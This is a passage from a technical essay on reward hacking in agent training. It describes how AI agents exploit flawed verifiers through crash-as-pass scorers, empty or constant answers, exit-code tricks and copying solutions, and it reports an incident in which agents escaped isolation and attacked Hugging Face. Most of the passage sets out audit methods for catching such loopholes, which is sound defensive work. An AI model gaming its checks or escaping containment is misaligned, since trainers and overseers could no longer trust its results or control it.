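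The flaws were there from the start, and agents began exploring early. But the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Zheng and colleagues report that agents did legitimate work first, which fits the idea that they search for exploits as a fallback. The timing of successes is weaker evidence, because an agent that submits soon after an exploit works will have its first success near the end, even if it started looking early.

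Many exploits combined several flaws, usually in the same order. The agent first saw something it was not supposed to see or gained control of a file it should not have been able to change. It then used that information or access to affect the score, for example through a scorer that treated a crash as a pass. Flaws that revealed hidden information came first in 69 episodes and last in four. Flaws in how the benchmark collected the score or handled failures came first in five episodes and last in 77.

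A policy that gets no reward for partial versions of a six-step exploit would almost never complete it by chance. But an agent also gets feedback from its environment, such as whether a file opened or a command worked, before it tries the next step. At about ten tries per step, it could complete all six steps in around 60 tries within one run. Even an elaborate exploit like error C might therefore be discoverable, provided the agent can tell whether each part has worked.

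Searching can also fail. In roughly a fifth of the episodes, the agent relied on something in its workspace that the verifier did not use.

### Paying to learn how the scorer works

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They concluded the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged information, and some risked or gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

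This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exploits spread because they sacrifice little reward. But many of the agents had impossible tasks, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little reward left to lose. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. In its technical report, OpenAI suggests that the improvised communication generalised from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. If so, some of the cooperation may have come from legitimate rewards rather than a verifier's mistakes.

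### From discovery to habit

To show that training turns discoveries into a habit of searching for loopholes, researchers would have to measure how often the agent searches at several points in training, always in fresh attempts with no earlier discovery in context. If the habit forms, searching should become more common on new tasks, including tasks with other kinds of flaw. An agent might also explore more simply because it has become more capable, so researchers would need a second training run on the same tasks with the flaws repaired. If searching rose just as much in that run, rewards for exploits would not be the cause.

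No published experiment combines all these measurements. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes a simpler case. In tasks where the agent searched for information and then made a single entry, it learned to put increasingly complex code into that entry. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong answers. Training clearly strengthened the exploit, but the agent used the same trick on many tasks instead of looking for a flaw specific to each task. A general check on the style of the entries stopped the exploit.

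OpenAI's report provides the closest evidence for a trained habit of searching. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a positive reward. In another, the agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. It explored the environment widely until it found another way to change the time, and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that such probing had become more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

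We would expect this rise if rewards for different discoveries strengthen the same procedure. But OpenAI reports no comparison run with the flaws repaired, so greater ability or persistence could explain part of the rise. OpenAI also says that most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A policy could learn these narrow procedures, which work on many tasks, without learning a general habit of looking for flaws.

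By contrast, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained an agent to repair software, and although it had tools and faced many flawed tests, it did not exploit the flaws more as training went on. The training runs may have been too short for it to learn to do so.

### Searching has rates and a cost of its own

One reply to the challenge is that the three conditions still apply, but to searching rather than to individual flaws. The propensity of searching is the share of attempts in which the policy looks for a flaw. Its acceptance rate is the share of tasks on which searching leads to a wrong response that the verifier accepts. If a policy searched in 2% of 256 responses per step and succeeded 32% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Rajan's audit, it would earn about 1.6 rewards per step for wrong responses. That is about 20 times the exposure of the isolated mistake in error B.

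Searching also has a cost, because it uses time and tokens that could have gone into honest work. If it lowers the honest success rate from b to b − c, the agent earns more overall only if

f > c / (1 − b + c)

Suppose searching costs five percentage points of honest success.

| Honest success without searching | Success rate that searching needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% |

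When a task has no honest solution, a policy loses no honest successes by searching for a flaw in the verifier, so any chance of finding one raises its expected reward. Training is therefore likely to reinforce searching mostly on hard tasks, as with blank answers.

The available evidence fits this prediction. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most models exploited loopholes more often when the games were harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. In the July incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore discussed about 47 times as often as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the exchange. A larger budget lets an agent search longer after honest work has failed. None of these comparisons involved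 training, so they support the account only indirectly.

The reply can't be tested if researchers choose the behaviour after seeing what the policy learned. Any exploit is an instance of doing whatever earns reward, which works on every task by definition, so they could always find a behaviour that is input-independent. Researchers therefore have to name the behaviour and measure its rates before training. "Looking for a flaw" may be too broad, since models that often read hidden solutions were no more likely to use bugs. Narrower behaviours, such as looking for a leaked answer or reading the source code for bugs, are probably better.

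Even when the behaviour is well defined, the account predicts less for searching than for fixed strings. Researchers can test whether a judge accepts an empty answer without involving the policy. But how often the verifier accepts the result of a search depends on the agent as well as the verifier, as the gap between the two Claude models in Rajan's audit shows. Training can also make an agent better at searching, so a rate measured before training may be too low by the time the agent starts to search more often.

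## How can trivial outputs reveal a loophole before training?

Developers test a fixed output, such as a blank answer, by submitting it on every task and counting how often the verifier accepts it. If the output is wrong on all those tasks, the fraction of tasks on which it passes is the exploit's success rate.

### Eight probes

A probe is an output that the developer knows to be worthless. Each of these tests for a different flaw.

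| Probe | What a pass can mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only spaces | The verifier never checks that there is an answer, or it counts an error as a pass |
| One symbol, such as "{" | The judge's verdict hardly depends on the response |
| An opener with no answer, such as "Solution" | The judge accepts the appearance of a solution |
| The prompt, repeated | The verifier looks for words or numbers that the prompt already contains |
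| A constant, or the most common answer | One answer fits a large share of the tasks |
| A correct solution cut off before the end | The judge rewards a good start, or the tests don't cover the last steps |
| An agent that does nothing | The task starts out solved, or the verifier checks only for damage |
| A program that exits at once, reporting success | The verifier relies on the exit code |

The procedure has seven steps:

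1. Set up the verifier exactly as training will use it, with the same judge prompt, answer parser and time limits.
2. Submit a correct solution to every task, and set aside the tasks where it fails.
3. Submit each probe to every task, several times if the verdicts vary.
4. Divide passes by attempts to get each probe's acceptance rate, overall and for each source and difficulty of task.
5. Read a sample of the passes and decide whether the output was really wrong.
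6. Sample the starting policy and count how often it produces each kind of output.
7. Rank the loopholes by exposure, repair the worst, and return to step 1.

Step 1 matters because a flaw can lie in the code around the verifier. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a case in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its reward function replays the reference solution to work out the correct final state of a database, and doesn't undo the changes afterwards. This didn't affect the benchmark's own runner, but Chen's code scored each episode again later, when the database already held the reference solution, and recorded a success rate of 94.3%. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 65.5%. A do-nothing agent should also have passed the faulty database check, but only if it had been run through Chen's code.

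Step 2 guards against a verifier that rejects everything. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, a guide to building cybersecurity tests, reports that a change in the Kali Linux operating system once made many tests impossible to solve. A probe would have scored zero on them, which could have been mistaken for a sign that the tests worked. Chen also recommends submitting a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling, and a reply that uses the required words without taking the required actions.

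### When doing nothing is correct

A trivial output can pass without any mistake by the verifier. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The verifier counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks. It did better than an agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. The corresponding share of retail tasks was 6%.

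Leaving the database unchanged is the right result here, but the agent was also supposed to look up the rule and explain it to the customer. The verifier scores silence the same as a justified refusal, which makes silence an exploit in training. By the growth condition, a policy that earned reward on 35% of these tasks would earn more by doing nothing on all of them.

*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of training environments based on Indian office work, checks refusals by comparing the agent's decision and reason code with independently derived ones. An agent that refuses without reading the order therefore fails. *Navital Gym* also tests agents that read nothing and always return an empty reply, a refusal or the most common answer. None should solve more than 25% of the tasks in an environment. On 76 customer-support tasks, the agent that always gave the most common answer solved 13%.

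But a fixed ceiling of 25% is too high for a weak policy. If the policy initially solves 10% of the tasks, a constant answer that solves 13% already satisfies the growth condition. A better ceiling is the policy's own average reward at the start of training.

Developers could also delete every task where inaction is correct, but then the policy never gets rewarded for declining. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that generates training environments, every request required the agent to change something. After supervised training on solutions to such tasks, two models became five to eight percentage points worse, on a separate benchmark, at recognising requests that none of their tools could meet. It is therefore safer to keep some tasks where inaction is correct and check the agent's reason for refusing.

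### What trivial outputs have found

Researchers tried constant answers on judges before RLVR became common. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. A GPT-4 judge compared each text with a real model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Plain appeals, such as a claim to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of the comparisons. But a text that imitated the judge's template, with a forged instruction to output nothing and two empty answers, won 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding an optimised string of odd symbols to the front raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

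This judge would have passed simple probes, so a clean result covers only the strings the developer tried. Simple strings are still the better place to start when the judge will be used for training, because a policy is far more likely to write them.

The do-nothing probe is now a routine check in agent environments. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write command-line tasks, requires the tests to fail on unchanged code and pass with the reference solution. According to the guide, an unexpected pass usually means that the script never ran the tests properly or that the tests can't fail. *Anchor* (2026) reports that a do-nothing agent earned no reward on any of its 300 business tasks, and *CFAgentBench* (2026) reports the same for 40 construction finance tasks.

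*CFAgentBench* concludes from this that no task can be solved by accident, but that conclusion is too strong, because an agent that does nothing can't stumble on a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games, uses a more suitable test, in which a program playing at random for up to a million steps must not complete any level beyond the tutorials.

Zarov and colleagues found 16 training environments for Avalon-M1 in which a trivial, constant answer earned much of the score.

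| Task | Trivial output | Its score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a graphics driver | Report that every shader program fails to compile | about 0.6 | best honest driver: 0.37 |
| Write a WebAssembly interpreter | Print "error" for every program | 28.74 | best honest result: about 38 |
| Find the ingredients for a molecule | Return the molecule itself | 0.67 | honest wrong answers: 0.37–0.59 |
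| Sort cryptographic test cases into valid and invalid | Toss a coin for each | about 12,200 | partial reference program: 1,500 |

The driver exploit worked because 93% of the visible compilation tests expected a failure. The policy had found some of these exploits during training. Of 225 attempts at the interpreter, 53 got exactly the score that printing "error" every time would get. The third row is an example of repeating the prompt, since a molecule shares most of its measured features with its ingredients.

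The coin toss passed because the environment multiplied the share of valid cases that the program accepted by the share of invalid cases that it rejected. A constant answer, such as accepting everything, scores 1 × 0 = 0, but tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For such tasks, Zarov and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which adds the two shares and subtracts 1. Accepting everything then scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

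The exit probe can reveal a broken reference as well as a broken test. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to reimplement a program that compares software version numbers. The verifier checked whether the new program agreed with the original, but the original was broken and reported success for every comparison. The agent noticed this after a few trials and received full reward for submitting a program that only exited with the success code.

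Tasks that give partial credit need a separate check. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) scores a dummy submission on each generated task and discards the task unless the hardest performance threshold is better than the dummy's score. A task can pass this filter even if the dummy reaches the easier thresholds. If training rewards reaching those thresholds, the developer should compare the dummy's score with the easiest one.

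### Comparing a lenient verifier with a strict one

Developers can also generate many wrong answers automatically, which software testers call fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. Each verifier had a lenient version with deliberate but realistic bugs and a strict version without them. If the lenient version accepts an answer that the strict version rejects, that answer is a candidate exploit and points to the missing check.

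The lenient verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time.

| Verifier | False-positive rate as checks are added |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | first number found 83% → marked final answer 23% → no contradictions 23% → exact value 0% |
| Tool calls | required fields 87% → tool name 75% → argument values 37% → no extra fields 25% → no duplicates 12% → nothing but the call 0% |
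| Programs | printed text accepted 55% → return value only 26% → hidden tests 0% |

A single check often removes most of the errors. Requiring a marked final answer removed nearly three quarters of the arithmetic errors, while looking for contradictions afterwards removed none. These figures depend on the order of the checks, because each check is counted only for the errors that earlier ones missed.

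Ray drew answers from a fixed pool and submitted them to the lenient verifiers, using only the reward as feedback. Two attempts were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and four were always enough. These results reflect the makeup of the pool more than the difficulty of finding exploits. If three quarters of the pool were exploits, two random draws would include one 94% of the time. Exploits are far rarer in a language model's output.

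The rest of the study is on the same toy scale. Ray wrote the tasks and planted the bugs, and the policy was a list of answer templates with one logit each rather than a language model. With the lenient arithmetic verifier, the policy's average reward reached 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. The growth condition predicts this result for separate logits, but the result doesn't show how fast a real policy would learn these exploits.

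A smaller test with existing software is more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter matcher accepted none of them, and both accepted all 40 correct answers. A third program, which checks the format of tool calls, also accepted no wrong answers, but it failed to parse any of its 80 test cases, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it detects wrong tool calls.

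### Sampling the starting policy

To work out exposure, the developer also needs each exploit's propensity, p. The chance of seeing no instance in n samples, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be 0.05, so

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

An exploit that appears in 1% of responses takes about 300 samples to find, and one that appears in 0.1% takes about 3,000. Error C appears in one in ten million responses, so finding it takes about 30 million samples.

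The same formula works in reverse. If an exploit doesn't appear in n samples, its propensity is probably below 3/n. Training with N responses per step then gives it an exposure of at most 3N/n, even if the verifier accepts it every time. To keep that limit below 0.2 rewards per step, roughly the exposure at which the word "Tuesday" still spread in Prime Intellect's experiment, the developer needs

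n = 3N/0.2 = 15N

That is the number of responses in 15 training steps, whatever the batch size. With 256 responses per step, it comes to 3,840, close to the 4,000 that Lyu and colleagues sampled. With the 8,192 responses per step that Huang and colleagues used, a sample of 4,000 would not rule out an exposure of about 6.

These samples should come from as many different tasks as possible, because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and they should be drawn at the temperature that training will use. Finding an exploit once gives only a rough estimate of its rate, p. After k sightings, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, so reducing it to 20% takes 25 sightings, or about 25/p samples.

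### A worked audit

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 mathematics tasks, and training will use 256 responses per step. The probes reveal three loopholes, and the developer searches 4,000 responses from the starting policy for all three. The judge accepts 20% of the 4,000 responses.

| Loophole | Acceptance | Sightings | Propensity | Exposure | Exposure minus expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
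| A full stop | 80% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| "Solution" and nothing else | 35% | 60 | 1.5% | 1.34 | +0.58 |
| A solution cut off before the answer | 12% | 480 | 12% | 3.69 | −2.46 |

The last column is 256 × p × (a − 0.2). It subtracts the rewards that the same number of average responses would earn.

The full stop has the highest acceptance rate, but the policy hardly ever writes one. It appeared only twice, so its true propensity could be as high as 0.18%. Even at that rate, its exposure would be 0.37, well below that of "Solution".

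Cut-off solutions have the highest exposure, but the judge accepts them less often than the policy's average response, so training should make them rarer. That may not hold on the hardest problems, where the policy might earn reward only 5% of the time. If the judge still accepts 12% of cut-off solutions there, they will become more common. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation at each difficulty level.

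"Solution" is the loophole to repair first. One possible repair is to reject any response that doesn't have a number in a marked place at the end, which would also stop the other two. The developer then needs a new probe that puts the same number there on every task.

If the policy does produce an exploit, the developer should also check how often the judge accepts the policy's own versions of it. A solution that the policy abandons halfway may fool the judge more or less often than a correct solution that the developer has cut short.

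### What an audit misses

Probes test only for flaws that somebody has thought of. Rajan cites a project in which AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks and succeeded on 323 (16%). A cheating agent can find task-specific exploits that no list of fixed strings would include. The Terminal-Bench team, which maintains a benchmark of such tasks, now runs both the reference solution and a cheating agent on each new task.

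Reading the verifier's code can suggest more probes. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, tested for one kind of database attack by looking for the command SLEEP in a log. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass by including the word anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%. A query containing only that word would have been an obvious probe.

Testing with trivial outputs also misses exploits that appear alongside a real attempt at the task, such as the trigger "Certainly". To test for these, the developer can add the trigger to complete but wrong solutions and see whether more of them pass.

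A blank program fails even a weak test suite, so finding isolated mistakes requires a different approach. Zhang's audit compares the starting policy's own programs under two test suites. Another option is to damage a correct solution slightly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, tested official benchmark verifiers with an empty patch and with the correct patch minus one added line. For command-line tasks, it also altered a single output file. These checks exposed defects in the verifiers.

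An exploit absent from the first sample may become common during training, after the policy has learned something related, so the developer has to sample again from later checkpoints. Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts from their run every one to three days. In one check, they looked for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning reward. They found many kinds of flaw in the policy's behaviour before they found them in the code.

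### The price of strictness

Every repair to a verifier risks making it reject correct answers. In *Veritas*, verifiers written by language models erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions rather than accepting wrong ones. Human-written tests have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in which developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

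Earlier experiments suggest that false negatives mostly delay learning, but they can also make the remaining loopholes more dangerous. Suppose honest work passes on 60% of tasks and an undiscovered exploit passes on 50%. Under this verifier, the exploit becomes rarer during training. If a repair closes a different loophole but also makes the verifier reject 30% of correct answers, honest work passes on only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of tasks. The exploit still passes on 50%, so it now satisfies the growth condition and can spread.

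Developers can measure how many more correct answers a new verifier rejects than the old one by running both on the same collection of correct answers, written in as many forms as possible. The policy's own correct responses are the most useful, because they take the forms that training will reward or reject. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for people who write tasks, also recommends submitting a partially correct solution, which can show whether the scoring distinguishes degrees of success.

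Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 environments because new, stricter checks blocked legitimate programs or because the grader hid results from the agent. They now let some checks report a problem without blocking the submission, and they repeat any blocking check before acting on its result.

### Why each repair needs a new audit

Acceptance rates measured before a repair no longer describe the verifier. Training on truncated answers lowered a judge's rates, but the fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues raised most of them.

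The ranking also changes. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the policy learned another, and Zarov and colleagues saw the same in software tasks. After they removed the later project history, 24 of 66 attempts in a follow-up audit had downloaded the code or the repair from GitHub instead. Those attempts earned 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

A fix that blocks one form of an exploit may leave other forms open. In another of their environments, the policy had to write a C compiler, and the verifier changed the names and spacing in the test programs so that a table of memorised outputs wouldn't match. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler. When the team also changed how the programs expressed constants and added redundant brackets, the table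 failed on 98.6% of them. They regard using new programs for every submission as the only complete fix.

Repeating an audit takes much less work than doing the first one. The developer can keep the probes as automatic tests that must score about zero, and run them whenever the verifier, the tasks or the surrounding software changes. The developer can also reuse the 4,000 sampled responses, because a new verifier can grade the old text. Terminal-Bench stores what each agent produced so that it can regrade the work after an update. The developer needs new samples only when the policy has changed, for example after another round of fine-tuning.
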